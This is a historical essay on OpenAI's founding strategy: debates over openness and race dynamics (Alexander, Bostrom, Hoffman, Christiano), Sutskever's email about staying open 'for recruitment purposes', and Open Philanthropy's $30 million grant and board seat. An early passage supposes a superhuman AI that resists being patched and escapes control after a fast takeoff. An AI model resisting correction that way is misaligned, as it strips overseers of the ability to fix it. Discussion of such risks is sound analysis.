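Dr. Amoral is faster because he skips the testing, so he wins if the two are otherwise evenly matched. Dr. Good can win only if the best researchers see the danger and join his team, giving him enough of a lead to take time for safety. If he then publishes what his team has learned, Dr. Amoral can download it, run it on his own supercomputer and skip the remaining precautions. Openness therefore lets the most careless developer in the world set the pace of AI development.

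How bad this is depends partly on how quickly AI improves. In a slow takeoff, AI moves gradually from below human ability to above it, and many groups have roughly equal systems and time to adjust them. Alexander agreed that OpenAI's plan made the most sense in that case. In a fast or "hard" takeoff, a system goes from the level of a cow to far beyond the human level in perhaps a month. Giving everyone an AI is then pointless, because there is hardly any time between the first useful AI and one that nobody controls.

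He gave several reasons to expect a fast takeoff. Evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows to the first spear-carrying hominids, but nuclear weapons followed only tens of thousands of years later. Modern humans are enormously more powerful than early humans, even though their brains differ very little in design. He also suspected that most of the hard design work lies well below the human level, and that after that an AI could improve mainly by growing bigger, which a human brain can't do because it has to fit through the birth canal. These analogies are better evidence that a fast takeoff is possible than that it is likely.

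How hard it is to control an AI also matters. Computers do what people tell them, which is often not what people meant. Google Maps still sometimes sent drivers towards cliffs after years of work by excellent engineers. Google could patch it, but a much more capable AI might resist being patched. And if takeoff is fast, tests on a system as intelligent as a cow reveal little about how its superhuman successor will behave.

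If takeoff is slow and control is easy, openness stops anyone from monopolising a useful technology and does little harm. If takeoff is fast and control is hard, openness gives a lethal machine to whoever is least careful. Alexander thought openness was also a mistake if takeoff was fast and control easy, because a single malicious user with access to the research could overpower a government before it had time to react. He had the least to suggest about a slow takeoff with hard control. Careless developers could still skip the tests, but their first failures would come from weaker systems, giving everyone else some chance to learn from them.

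Alexander then argued that openness gains little even where it works best. Microsoft had dominated personal computing, and rivals had still overtaken it. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so the poor would probably get it too. Governments break up or regulate companies that grow too powerful, unless takeoff is so fast that they don't notice in time. He admitted that he would rather live under constitutional government than under Google's founders, but he considered that far less important than the likely destruction of the human race.

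A founder had the most room to disagree with Alexander on this point. Extinction is worse than rule by Google, but the case for openness also depends on how likely each outcome is, and Alexander didn't estimate either probability. Someone who thought a Google takeover was quite likely and a fast takeoff quite unlikely could accept all his reasoning about Dr. Amoral and still prefer openness.

He was also answering a bolder promise than the one in the announcement. His quotation from it lacks the word "safely", as does the copy now on OpenAI's website. But Altman's remark to Levy about making everything available gave him good reason to read it that way. He ended by hoping that the founders had a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly, and they had discussed one privately only a month before.

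### The private reply

On 2 January 2016, someone whose name is withheld in the court papers sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay. The sender had seen Musk and others from OpenAI praising open-source AI in interviews and warned that their approach might be "actually very dangerous". Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever.

Sutskever answered within an hour. He accepted that in the case Alexander cared about, where takeoff is hard and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything helps someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware. He wrote that it would "make sense to start being less open" as the lab got closer to building AI. He said the "open" in the lab's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy in the meantime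 "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied, "Yup".

The email has become famous as evidence of bad faith, and OpenAI's lawyer used it against Musk at the 2026 trial, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. But the idea behind it was already in Altman's plan of June 2015, which included a continuing conversation about what to open-source and what to keep back. In March 2016 Brockman was also willing to have *Wired* print that the lab might not immediately share a potentially dangerous technology, though it would give away all the benefits of its research. He said so in an answer he drafted for one of the magazine's fact-checkers.

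The part about recruitment is harder to defend. While the public heard that openness was good for the world, Sutskever was telling his colleagues that it was good for hiring, for now. Both may have been true, but a researcher who joined because the lab shared its science had no way of knowing that its leaders expected to stop sharing it.

### Bostrom on openness

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) treated the question more thoroughly. He knew of no earlier academic work directly on it. He thanked many people for comments, including all three founders of DeepMind. His main distinction was between the effects openness has now and those it would have close to the arrival of superintelligent AI.

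Bostrom thought more openness was probably good in the short run. If a lab publishes its code and methods, more people can use them at almost no extra cost, though the gain would be small because most AI research was already public. Openness might also speed the field up a little, and he expected faster progress in the near term to do more good than harm, for example by reducing the 1.2 million deaths a year on the roads. He also noticed, as Sutskever had, that the most talented young researchers want to publish to make their names, so any lab has a selfish reason to let them.

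In the long run, he cared more about how close the race would be than about its speed. He thought one lab's openness would have only a modest effect on when superintelligence arrived, but openness in general could have a large effect on how many developers were near the front when it did. In the terms of the 2013 race model, openness shrinks the leader's lead, because developers with the same algorithms differ only in computing power and data.

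Bostrom gave two examples of why a developer might need a lead. In the first, a team has a working AI but needs another six months to design and test a way to control it. If a rival is three months behind, the team can't take the six months without losing its lead, perhaps to someone less careful. In the second, a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer far ahead could accept that for a while and use the time to negotiate with others, but one in a close race could not. The more competitors there are, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

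Bostrom granted the founders' main political claim, that openness makes it less likely that a small group will capture the benefits of AI, and he quoted Musk making that argument. But he doubted Altman's claim to Levy that many AIs would keep each other in check. AIs built from the same published code might all have the same flaw. Even if they did hold each other back, people would not necessarily benefit. Bostrom pointed out that the existence of many competing humans did little to help the other hominid species that once shared the planet.

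Open publishing could also help Google, the company OpenAI was founded to oppose, because when algorithms are free, the advantage goes to whoever owns the most computers. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's first researchers, who had since moved to Musk's car company Tesla, made the same point in a January 2018 email that Field quotes. He wrote that if OpenAI could not seriously compete with Google but kept publishing, it might be "making things worse", because Google could easily copy any advance and use it at scale.

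Bostrom mainly objected to sharing science and code late in the race. He thought labs should share safety techniques almost without reservation, and he generally welcomed openness about a lab's goals and governance. Outsiders might also catch dangers that a lab's own staff were too optimistic to see. By this standard the founders should have published their rule, because an outsider could then have pointed out that the holders of the second key were the people running the lab.

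Bostrom also considered the policy that Sutskever had described, of starting open and closing later. He thought that if AGI was far off, early publications would do little harm, since the ideas would have spread by the final stage anyway. But one of the best reasons for openness was that rivals who expect to share the benefits of AGI have less reason to rush. They will expect this only if they believe the lab's promise, and Bostrom wrote that openness the lab could later reverse "cannot serve as a credible commitment" to share.

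This answers Alexander's worry about Dr. Amoral but undermines the founders' own argument. If OpenAI stopped sharing its research in time, careless developers would not get its most dangerous work. But the world would then depend on OpenAI to distribute the benefits voluntarily, much as it would have depended on Google.

### If AI was coming anyway

In his first email, Altman moved quickly from claiming that AI can't be stopped to claiming that someone other than Google should develop it first. The first claim was plausible, since Google, Facebook, Microsoft and the Chinese company Baidu all had strong AI groups by 2015 and no government was trying to stop them. But even if nobody could stop AI, a new lab could affect how soon it arrived and how many groups competed to build it. The new lab would also join Google in the race rather than replace it.

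Some simple algebra shows what else the argument needs. Let *r* be the chance of disaster if the new lab does not exist and Google gets to AGI first. Suppose the new lab wins with probability *q*, and that the chance of disaster is then *o*. If Google wins after all, with a rival close behind, the chance is *g*. Founding the lab makes the world safer only if

*qo* + (1 − *q*)*g* < *r*.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose *r* is 30%, competition raises Google's risk to 40%, and the new lab is careful enough to keep its own at 20%. The lab then has to win more than half the time to reduce the overall risk. If its arrival did not raise Google's risk, any chance of winning would be enough. Altman's claim that AI can't be stopped leaves open how much a rival would hurry Google, and most of the disagreement is about that. The blogger Benjamin Hoffman argued against OpenAI on these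 grounds in 2017.

The founders could reply that this calculation counts only accidents, while they also feared what Google would do with an AGI that worked. If that danger adds 20 percentage points to both of Google's figures, the new lab needs to win only a quarter of the time. But this assumes that nobody could misuse the new lab's AGI. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that they shared his fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, and that the structure he was negotiating for OpenAI could make Musk a dictator. If the risk of misuse also adds 20 points to the new lab's figure, the lab again has to win more than half the time.

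The founders have a better reply based on hiring. Good researchers were scarce, and some of OpenAI's came from Google, including Sutskever. Each person who moved slowed Google a little, so the new lab partly divided the existing effort instead of adding to it. However, the $1 billion pledge was new money, and so were the raises that OpenAI paid to keep its staff from leaving for DeepMind. Higher pay and a famous new nonprofit also give students a reason to enter the field.

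The founders' fear of Google also made a dangerous race more likely, because it was enmity in the sense used in the 2013 model. Musk told Brockman in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won. That month he also put the chance of DeepMind creating AGI within two or three years at probably more than 10%, and said it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. He wanted OpenAI to have "a high sense of urgency". Sutskever replied that nobody could build AGI yet because the field lacked key ideas. He was right about the timing, and a lab that believed Musk's estimate would have had less patience for precautions than the facts justified.

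By Musk's recollection, Google had close to a monopoly on AI at the time. If so, it also had a long lead, which Hassabis, according to Tallinn, planned to use for safety work. If Google's lead was short, other companies would probably have prevented a monopoly without OpenAI. To justify a new lab, the founders needed reason to think that Google had a long lead and would not use it for safety. DeepMind's refusal to reveal whether its ethics board had ever met gave them some evidence, but not proof, that it would not.

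The founders had also considered influencing the pace of AI development through regulation. Altman's June 2015 plan mentions a public letter calling for it. He advised waiting to release the letter until the lab was under way, when he could present it as the result of thinking about what constraints the world needed for safety. He may have been right that more people would sign it then, but this meant the founders put off seeking government limits on AI until they had a lab that would be subject to them.

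### What Musk said in 2026

In July 2026 several news outlets reported that Musk now thought OpenAI had made the race worse. The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026) reported that he had unintentionally accelerated "the AI race he hoped to slow down". In the source, The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), he said that he had created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, and that Anthropic had then spun out of OpenAI and become the leader. "It seems like my actions have really accelerated AI," he said, adding that this had not been his intention. He did not mention a race in that passage.

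The difference matters if Bostrom was right that close competition is more dangerous than speed. But the events Musk described, in which a new lab appeared and then produced another lab that overtook it, fit the charge about competition at least as well as the charge about speed.

Musk's recollection is weak evidence of what he believed in 2015, because when he gave it he owned a competing lab and had recently lost his case against OpenAI. He did have some doubts early on. In April 2016 he asked Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, to sell OpenAI one of its first new supercomputers, and described the lab's goal as safe AGI, "hopefully not paving the road to hell with good intentions". By 2026 he had decided that "all roads lead to acceleration of AI" and that he could either be sad about it or join in. Altman had given him much the same reason for starting OpenAI.

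## Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant and its seat on OpenAI's board, 2017

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million and placed its own executive director on the board. OpenAI's founders had already created a second AGI lab fifteen months earlier, so the question for Open Philanthropy was whether it could make that lab more careful by joining it.

Holden Karnofsky was Open Philanthropy's executive director. According to *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, he had left the hedge fund Bridgewater and in 2007 founded GiveWell, which evaluates charities. In 2011 GiveWell formed a partnership with Good Ventures, which Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had set up to give away most of their fortune. The partnership later became Open Philanthropy. Its AI grants followed effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and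 effort do the most good. Effective altruists often multiply the size of a benefit by its probability, so even a small chance of preventing a catastrophe can justify a large grant.

### The terms

Open Philanthropy set out the grant's terms in *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), a web page that OpenAI's staff reviewed before publication. The foundation would pay $10 million a year for three years and receive no shares. Karnofsky would join the board and, together with one other director, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. He planned to visit the lab about once a week for staff meetings.

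OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy responded by proposing this grant, which was for general support, so OpenAI could spend it on anything. Open Philanthropy described most of OpenAI's work at the time as advancing the state of the art.

Open Philanthropy expected the money itself to do some good, but it wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". Above all, it wanted to help shape how OpenAI approached safety and governance. By that reasoning, the grant would be a poor one if the partnership produced no benefits, no matter how much good research the money funded.

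The partnership had few formal guarantees. Open Philanthropy did not mention a fixed term for Karnofsky's seat, a right to choose his successor, or any conditions on the second and third payments. It described his job mostly as advocacy. He would encourage alignment research, "to the extent that there is promising work to be done", along with intensive study of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. He would also help connect OpenAI with groups that worried about AI risk, such as FHI. Open Philanthropy did not list slowing OpenAI down among his tasks, and basic research at an AI lab can easily be capabilities research.

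### The case for joining a lab

Open Philanthropy wanted a close relationship with one of the few organisations in industry that were openly trying to build transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It also wanted the lab to be advancing the field and to employ leading researchers. Relying largely on its technical advisers, it concluded that OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best. It thought Vicarious might fit too, but the company published too little for it to tell.

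The possibility that transformative AI would arrive soon was a major reason for the size of the grant. Open Philanthropy thought its work on AI risk would matter most if such AI arrived within 20 years, or sooner. In that case, it thought OpenAI was fairly likely to be "an extraordinarily important organization", with far more influence than any group that worked only on reducing risk. This argument required only that transformative AI might arrive early and that a seat at OpenAI would be very valuable if it did.

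But speeding up a lab also does the most harm if AGI arrives early, because the world then has the least time to prepare. The argument shows that OpenAI might have an enormous effect, but not whether $30 million would make that effect better.

The foundation also expected safety work to gain legitimacy. If a leading lab took the risks seriously, other researchers would find it easier to do so, and talented people who wanted to work on safety would have better career options. Critics of engagement worried that it would also give the lab legitimacy. A grant could do both, and a donor might reasonably think the exchange worthwhile, but Open Philanthropy described only the benefits to safety work.

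Finally, the foundation hoped that working closely with OpenAI would show it how the field was developing and which ways of reducing risk were likely to work, and would help it form relationships with top researchers. It thought planning ten or more years ahead was very hard, so it preferred to be able to respond to events rather than bet on any one line of research. Jaan Tallinn valued his investments for similar reasons. These benefits would come even if Karnofsky lost every board vote, so they are the safest part of the case for the grant, though they are also the hardest for an outsider to check.

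The grant and board seat rested on an assumption Open Philanthropy had stated in 2016, when explaining a grant to MIRI, that safety research seemed most promising when closely coupled with cutting-edge capabilities research. It called this an intuition it shared with its advisers, and added that it remained to be seen what safety work the top labs would produce. Someone who thought the important problems were theoretical and could be worked on anywhere would have had much less reason to want a seat at OpenAI.

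### Openness, personal ties and the missing race

Open Philanthropy admitted that it had initially disagreed with OpenAI, whose launch announcement stressed distributing AI widely. The foundation thought that this might reduce the risks but might also increase them, for example if institutions needed to keep some breakthroughs secure to prevent accidents or misuse. It knew the main published objection, Scott Alexander's "Should AI Be Open?", which it listed among its sources.

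Open Philanthropy was reassured by a newer statement on OpenAI's website, which said the lab expected, in the long term, to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns. The founders' emails about becoming less open were still private, so the only public evidence that the disagreement was over was a sentence or two on a website. Open Philanthropy still expected its assumptions to differ from those of OpenAI's leaders. It counted this in the grant's favour, because it thought shared values and different assumptions would make for productive discussion. This argument is somewhat less persuasive because Open Philanthropy would presumably have counted complete agreement in the grant's favour too.

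The foundation also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Few people understood both deep learning and the worries about it, and many of them knew each other, so these ties do not show that the grant was a favour. But the foundation had relied on its technical advisers to identify the labs that mattered most, and at least two of those advisers worked at one of the labs identified. It said it had also consulted other organisations, including safety groups and AI labs, but did not name them or report what they thought.

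In its published case for the grant, Open Philanthropy did not weigh the risk of a race. It did not estimate how much faster OpenAI would move with another $10 million a year, or discuss how DeepMind might respond to a stronger rival, although it named the two as the leading labs of their kind. The 2013 race model describes this danger, and the foundation's staff knew of it, since Dewey, its officer for AI risk, spoke publicly about racing in 2017. They may well have discussed it before making the grant, as they warned that explaining their full thinking about its size would be "prohibitively difficult". Readers in 2017 could see the benefits the foundation expected but could not judge how it had weighed this risk.

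The same gap appears in the questions Open Philanthropy planned to ask later. It would ask whether the partnership had produced concrete differences in OpenAI's activities or changes in its own thinking, whether it was still well aligned with OpenAI's leaders on the key issues, and whether OpenAI was still one of the few leading groups in talent and likely progress towards transformative AI. Open Philanthropy treated such progress as a reason to stay involved, although a critic would have counted faster progress as part of the harm. The foundation planned an informal review each year and a deeper one after three years, before any renewal. The deeper review would consider whether OpenAI was a significant positive force, or whether the foundation's involvement was helping it become one.

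### What MIRI got

Open Philanthropy had treated MIRI very differently. In 2016 it gave the institute $500,000, a sixtieth of what it would soon give OpenAI, after an unusually thorough review. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics reviewed five pieces of work MIRI had submitted, and Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. The reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

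MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made real progress, the reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they discussed the work for much longer than they had time to. The foundation admitted that its judgment was uncertain and that few people were clearly qualified to make it, but it still rejected a larger grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. Its advisers strongly agreed that MIRI's theoretical research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years, the case in which the foundation expected OpenAI to matter most.

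In October 2017 Open Philanthropy increased its support for MIRI to $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, compared with $10 million a year for OpenAI. A machine-learning researcher it trusted had given a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical given the balance of its advisers' opinions, but it was persuaded by the review that MIRI's research had a real chance of being extremely valuable.

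The $30 million grant to OpenAI was far more than MIRI had plans to use, so the foundation could not simply have sent the money there instead. MIRI's whole budget was about $2 million a year. Its executive director, Nate Soares, said in 2016 that with $3 million to $4 million a year and two years of reserves he would stop spending extra time on fundraising. He said anything more would go into prizes for solving open problems, for which MIRI wanted about $5 million.

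The difference in scrutiny is harder to explain. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was sixty times as large as its grant to MIRI, yet it reported visits and conversations but no comparable review of OpenAI's research. This is partly because it was paying MIRI for research and OpenAI for a partnership. That may be reasonable, but it meant MIRI had to show that its work was good, while OpenAI had to show that it was important and willing to listen. Christiano and Amodei were among the four advisers who reviewed MIRI's papers. Christiano was the most optimistic of the advisers about MIRI, which counts against the suspicion that their involvement biased the review.

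In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, Open Philanthropy explained that it had kept its 2016 grant to MIRI small partly because a large one might signal "a stronger endorsement from us than was warranted". By October 2017 it worried less about this, because it had made several more grants in the field. So before it gave OpenAI any money, Open Philanthropy already believed that people treated the size of its grants as a sign of approval.

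### The price of a seat

The blogger Benjamin Hoffman thought OpenAI had wanted Open Philanthropy's approval. The $30 million was only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged, and some people had called the board seat surprisingly cheap. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that if the money meant little to OpenAI, it must have given up the seat for something else, most obviously the foundation's public support. He called this "mutual validation". By his count, the grant was also larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, which made the support hard to miss.

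The post drew replies within hours, and Hoffman completed his argument in answering them. He said that either the donation materially scales up OpenAI or it doesn't. If it didn't, Open Philanthropy had lent OpenAI its reputation. If it did, Open Philanthropy had paid for capabilities research and was enlarging a lab that he thought increased the danger from AI, a view he defended at length elsewhere.

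A commenter called Aceso Under Glass, who disclosed a friendship with the person most closely linking the two organisations, asked for evidence that OpenAI needed anyone's endorsement. The commenter argued that OpenAI already had famous founders, plenty of funding and all the talent it wanted. It might have been glad to give Karnofsky a seat for free, and charged for it only to make refusing other organisations easier. Hoffman thought much of this was probably true, but compatible with his own explanation. If OpenAI had wanted only advice, it could have asked Karnofsky for a conversation. To Hoffman, the donation and board seat looked like an exchange of support for some say in OpenAI's direction.

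Commenters suggested that the grant was really for a secret project, or that Open Philanthropy had $30 million to spend and nowhere else to put it. Hoffman distrusted these friendlier explanations, partly because either would mean that Open Philanthropy had misled the public when it wrote that the case for the grant rested on partnership. He preferred to judge the explanation it had given.

Another commenter said the grant had misled nobody. She knew of no one, among her friends or online, who had concluded from it that OpenAI must be serious about safety. Hoffman answered that he was less worried about people who already followed the subject than about someone who came to it a year later with money or time to give. That person would see that the foundation effective altruists trusted most had funded OpenAI under the heading of AI risk. If it also funded MIRI and the other safety groups,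 and none of them publicly criticized OpenAI, the newcomer would take this for a consensus.

The foundation's own caution about MIRI supports his account of how a grant signals approval. If a large grant to MIRI could suggest too much approval, so could a much larger one to OpenAI. When the foundation published its frank review of MIRI, it expected substantial interest from other donors, so it knew that people looked to it for guidance. This does not prove that OpenAI wanted the endorsement, or that anyone gave money or took a job because of it.

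A third commenter disputed the figure of 3%. Backers had pledged a billion dollars but had not necessarily paid it, so $30 million might be a much larger share of what OpenAI could spend. The commenter added that the grant might be a trial that the foundation would extend if it went well, so OpenAI could expect more than $30 million. Hoffman replied that in that case his objection to scaling up the lab applied.

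Aceso Under Glass noticed that this made the price irrelevant. If OpenAI was dangerous, supporting it was a mistake even at a bargain price, and if it was not, endorsing it did no great harm. The dilemma shows that the foundation gave up something of value either way, but whether it gave up too much depends on one's view of OpenAI and of Karnofsky's chances of changing it.

### Three per cent or a fifth

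The commenter was right about the pledges. In March 2024 OpenAI disclosed that as a nonprofit it had raised less than $45 million from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from other donors (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024, *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans*). Open Philanthropy's $30 million was about 22% of that total of roughly $135 million. TechStory, a technology news site and a weaker source, cites the nonprofit's tax filings for a total of $133.2 million through 2021, which gives almost the same share.

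Annual figures are a better guide to how much the lab would have noticed a payment. Civic Intelligence, a site that carries data from nonprofits' tax returns, lists OpenAI's 2018 revenue as $49,968,631 on its tax return and $29,968,631 in its audited accounts. OpenAI's 2020 return reports revenue of $31.9 million for 2019 and $3.5 million for 2020, by which time a new for-profit company was raising the money. The annual shares below assume that Open Philanthropy paid one $10 million instalment each calendar year.

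| Measure of OpenAI's funding | Total | Grant's share |
|---|---|---|
| Pledges at the launch, December 2015 | $1 billion | 3% |
| Donations, by OpenAI's 2024 account | about $135 million | 22% |
| Donations through 2021, from tax filings | $133.2 million | 23% |
| Revenue in 2018, tax return | $50.0 million | 20% |
| Revenue in 2018, audited accounts | $30.0 million | 33% |
| Revenue in 2019, tax return | $31.9 million | 31% |

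The grant supplied between a fifth and a third of OpenAI's income while it lasted, and was not much less than Musk gave. KTVU's *Live updates* from the 2026 trial put his early funding at $38 million and described the nonprofit as funded primarily by him, but on these figures he supplied well under a third of the total.

This weakens Hoffman's original post, which relied on the money being trivial, and strengthens the objection he fell back on in the comments. Nobody in April 2017 could have known the final totals. But OpenAI had said in its launch announcement that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the billion in the next few years, which should have made anyone wary of treating 3% as a measure of how much the grant mattered to the lab.

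The larger share also has an advantage for Open Philanthropy, because a donor who supplies a fifth or more of a lab's income can put more pressure on it by threatening to leave than one who supplies 3%. A smaller grant would have done less harm because it would have scaled up OpenAI less, but it would also have made OpenAI's leaders less likely to listen to Karnofsky.

Open Philanthropy disliked providing too much of any organisation's budget, since the grantee might then answer mainly to the foundation, and people might hold the foundation more responsible for the grantee's actions than it wished. It was comfortable with its share of OpenAI's funding. Even a third would have been less than the half of MIRI's budget that it aimed to provide from October 2017, so the later figures do not show that it was wrong to be comfortable. However, they make it harder to treat Open Philanthropy as a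 minor supporter of what OpenAI did next.

### Karnofsky's years on the board

Very little is public about what Karnofsky did with the seat. Moskovitz, whose money it was, addressed the question years later on an online forum for effective altruists. He was unsure what he could legally share, but wrote that Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and had encouraged the other leaders to spend time thinking about them. He added that it is hard to establish what any one director changed. According to one second-hand account, someone at Open Philanthropy said that the seat had led to good changes, but that she could not describe them because of a confidentiality agreement.

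Karnofsky defended the grant on the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2023. He said the seat had let the foundation help with OpenAI's governance "at a crucial early time in their development", but gave no example of a decision it had changed. The transcript garbles his overall verdict, though he seems to have meant that the grant was one of the foundation's better ones.

He did address the drawback that the foundation had left out in 2017, agreeing that faster progress in AI was bad, other things being equal, because it left less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and probably cared more about the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place. He also distinguished the effect of OpenAI from the effect of the grant, much of which was about taking part in early decisions rather than boosting the lab. These were his views six years later, so they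 don't show how he weighed the risk of a race when he made the grant.

The evidence for influence is therefore thin, and it comes from the man who held the seat and the man who paid for it. Evidence about almost any board would have the same limits, since directors owe their companies confidentiality, but this is a serious weakness in engagement as a strategy for people outside the lab. The foundation's first follow-up question was whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to OpenAI's activities, and after several years neither man could point to one in public.

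Karnofsky stayed on the board after the grant's three years of funding ended in 2020. The foundation lost its seat in 2021, when he was one of nine directors. He left because his wife, Daniela Amodei, who had worked at OpenAI, had helped found its rival Anthropic. In 2017, the foundation had disclosed the same personal ties as a possible bias in making the grant.

Helen Toner, a policy expert at Georgetown University who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. Many people saw her as Karnofsky's replacement, though the foundation seems to have had no formal right to a successor. She was on the board when it dismissed Altman in November 2023, and she resigned after he returned days later. Hetzner (2024) reported that she later accused Altman of repeated dishonesty. If she was right, a director could learn less about the lab than the foundation had hoped.

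Some critics of the grant say the failed dismissal proves that a seat was never worth much. Its defenders answer that Altman could easily have stayed out, and that a fair judgment must consider what was likely in 2017. Both have a point, since the board had the legal authority to dismiss him but could not stop staff and investors from taking his side.

### Whether OpenAI could have done without the money

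Moskovitz thought critics of the grant assumed it had helped create OpenAI. He put the chance that the lab would not have started without it at "effectively 0%". He is right, since OpenAI had a staff, famous backers and large pledges before the foundation paid anything.

His critics answered that this is the wrong baseline. Most of them were comparing what happened with a world in which OpenAI still existed but had less money, accepted worse terms from investors, or had to do something else it would rather have avoided. If any of these would have slowed its research, the grant sped it up.

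In reply, Moskovitz said he was sceptical that the foundation's involvement had sped up AI, and he hoped it had slowed it down. After rereading messages from the time and talking to Karnofsky, he thought that without the grant OpenAI would most likely have raised its next round of money sooner and then created its for-profit company before 2019. Alternatively, the original funders might have given more.

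Without the grant, OpenAI might have had to go to investors in 2018 instead of 2019, with fewer results to show them. This is a rough estimate based on its accounts. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, so its total spending that year was a little over $30 million. In 2018 it spent $36.1 million before salaries. The whole grant would have covered about a year at the 2017 rate, and less afterwards.

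How much that would have mattered depends on how research produces results. One critic compared it to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has perhaps a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough that brings in far more money. On those invented odds, a lab with $105 million has a 65% chance of at least one breakthrough, and one with $135 million has a 74% chance, so a grant that supplied a fifth of the donations would have noticeably improved OpenAI's prospects. If the lab could have drawn on the full $1 billion, the grant would have made almost no difference, because a breakthrough would have been almost certain without it.

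The reply was that investors do not wait for a breakthrough. OpenAI's researchers had excellent reputations, and it needed only enough progress to raise another $30 million or so, far less than the $1 billion Microsoft invested in 2019. This argument is reasonable, although money raised at a lower valuation or from less patient investors might have left the lab in a weaker position. Critics also asked why OpenAI would give up something as valuable as a board seat if it could have found the money elsewhere.

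Moskovitz replied that young companies routinely give board seats to their major investors and that Altman had not been bargaining. He recalled Altman's attitude as "hey would you like to join in on this?", with no hard feelings if the answer was no. This differs slightly from the foundation's 2017 account, in which OpenAI asked about funding for safety research and Open Philanthropy responded with the larger idea, though both accounts could describe the same conversations.

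If Altman was as relaxed about the money as Moskovitz remembered, the grant probably did little to speed up OpenAI. But that raises Hoffman's question again of what OpenAI wanted from the foundation if it did not need the $30 million. It may have wanted Karnofsky's advice, or a director who would hold it to its promises. Altman's 2015 emails about a "second key" suggest that he had at least thought about such checks. OpenAI may also have wanted the good opinion of the people most likely to criticise it. The foundation's defenders cannot easily play down both the money and the endorsement, because the less OpenAI needed the money, the more likely it is that it valued the endorsement.

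## Whether OpenAI made a race more likely, and how OpenAI answered, 2017–2020

People arguing over the board seat took OpenAI's existence for granted. Shortly before he wrote about the price of the seat, Benjamin Hoffman had made the larger charge that the lab put everyone in more danger by doing what its founders had set it up to do. He published *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* on his blog at the start of April 2017 and also posted it on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worried about AI. An OpenAI researcher replied within days. The lab itself answered over the next three years through what it promised, withheld and published.

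### Harm on either assumption

In 2017 nobody knew whether deep learning, the method DeepMind and OpenAI mostly relied on, would lead to superintelligence or stop improving long before that. Hoffman argued that OpenAI did harm in either case.

If deep learning did lead to AGI, Hoffman thought the harm was a race. He believed DeepMind had been far enough ahead to pause and check its work if it came close to doing something really dangerous. OpenAI, as "a credible close competitor", took away that room to pause. He thought competition made DeepMind more dangerous, however much anyone already distrusted it. By publishing its results, OpenAI also helped others catch up, including people who might care less about safety than either lab did.

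In the 2013 race model, teams cut corners because they don't want a rival to win. Hoffman described a race that could start even between teams that only wanted to avoid a disaster. One team worries that the other will release something dangerous, so it skips some precautions to finish first. The other team notices the hurry, trusts itself more than its rival, and rushes out an AI that is probably safe. This can happen whenever each team knows more about its own precautions than about the other's, which is true of almost any two labs.

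Hoffman thought deep learning probably would not lead to superintelligence. In that case, a second lab could do little direct damage, and sharing its work might do a lot of good. But OpenAI presented ordinary AI research as a way to reach safe superintelligence, and he thought this diverted money and attention from groups working on the long-term problem, such as MIRI and FHI. His example was Open Philanthropy's grant, which would also take up some of the time Holden Karnofsky had for AI safety. Hoffman also expected that people newly worried about AI would have more trouble finding the long-term groups if a lab that mostly did capabilities research dominated the public image of AI safety.

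Together the two cases cover every possibility about deep learning, which makes the argument look stronger than it is, because each case depends on further assumptions. The race case requires that DeepMind had a long lead and would have used it to work on safety. The distraction case requires that MIRI and FHI could have used the money and people that went to OpenAI, and MIRI had no plans for anything like $30 million. The cases also weaken each other, since the more likely it is that OpenAI was working on a dead end, the less its rivalry with DeepMind matters. Hoffman wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if his opinion changed a lot, and that he was publishing because he thought people should work the question out in public.

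### Another lab with good intentions

Paul Christiano, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, replied on Hoffman's blog, speaking only for himself. He agreed that more groups are generally harder to coordinate, but thought Hoffman overstated the effect. He argued that a new group with good enough intentions was nearly as likely to help as to hurt, because people who all want to make the world better can talk freely and make credible commitments to each other. He asked whether Hoffman, if he were in Elon Musk's position and thought Google and DeepMind were likely to act destructively, would leave AGI to them because one more lab makes things worse, all else equal. Christiano suspected that they really disagreed about whether OpenAI would be more committed than the others to making AI go well.

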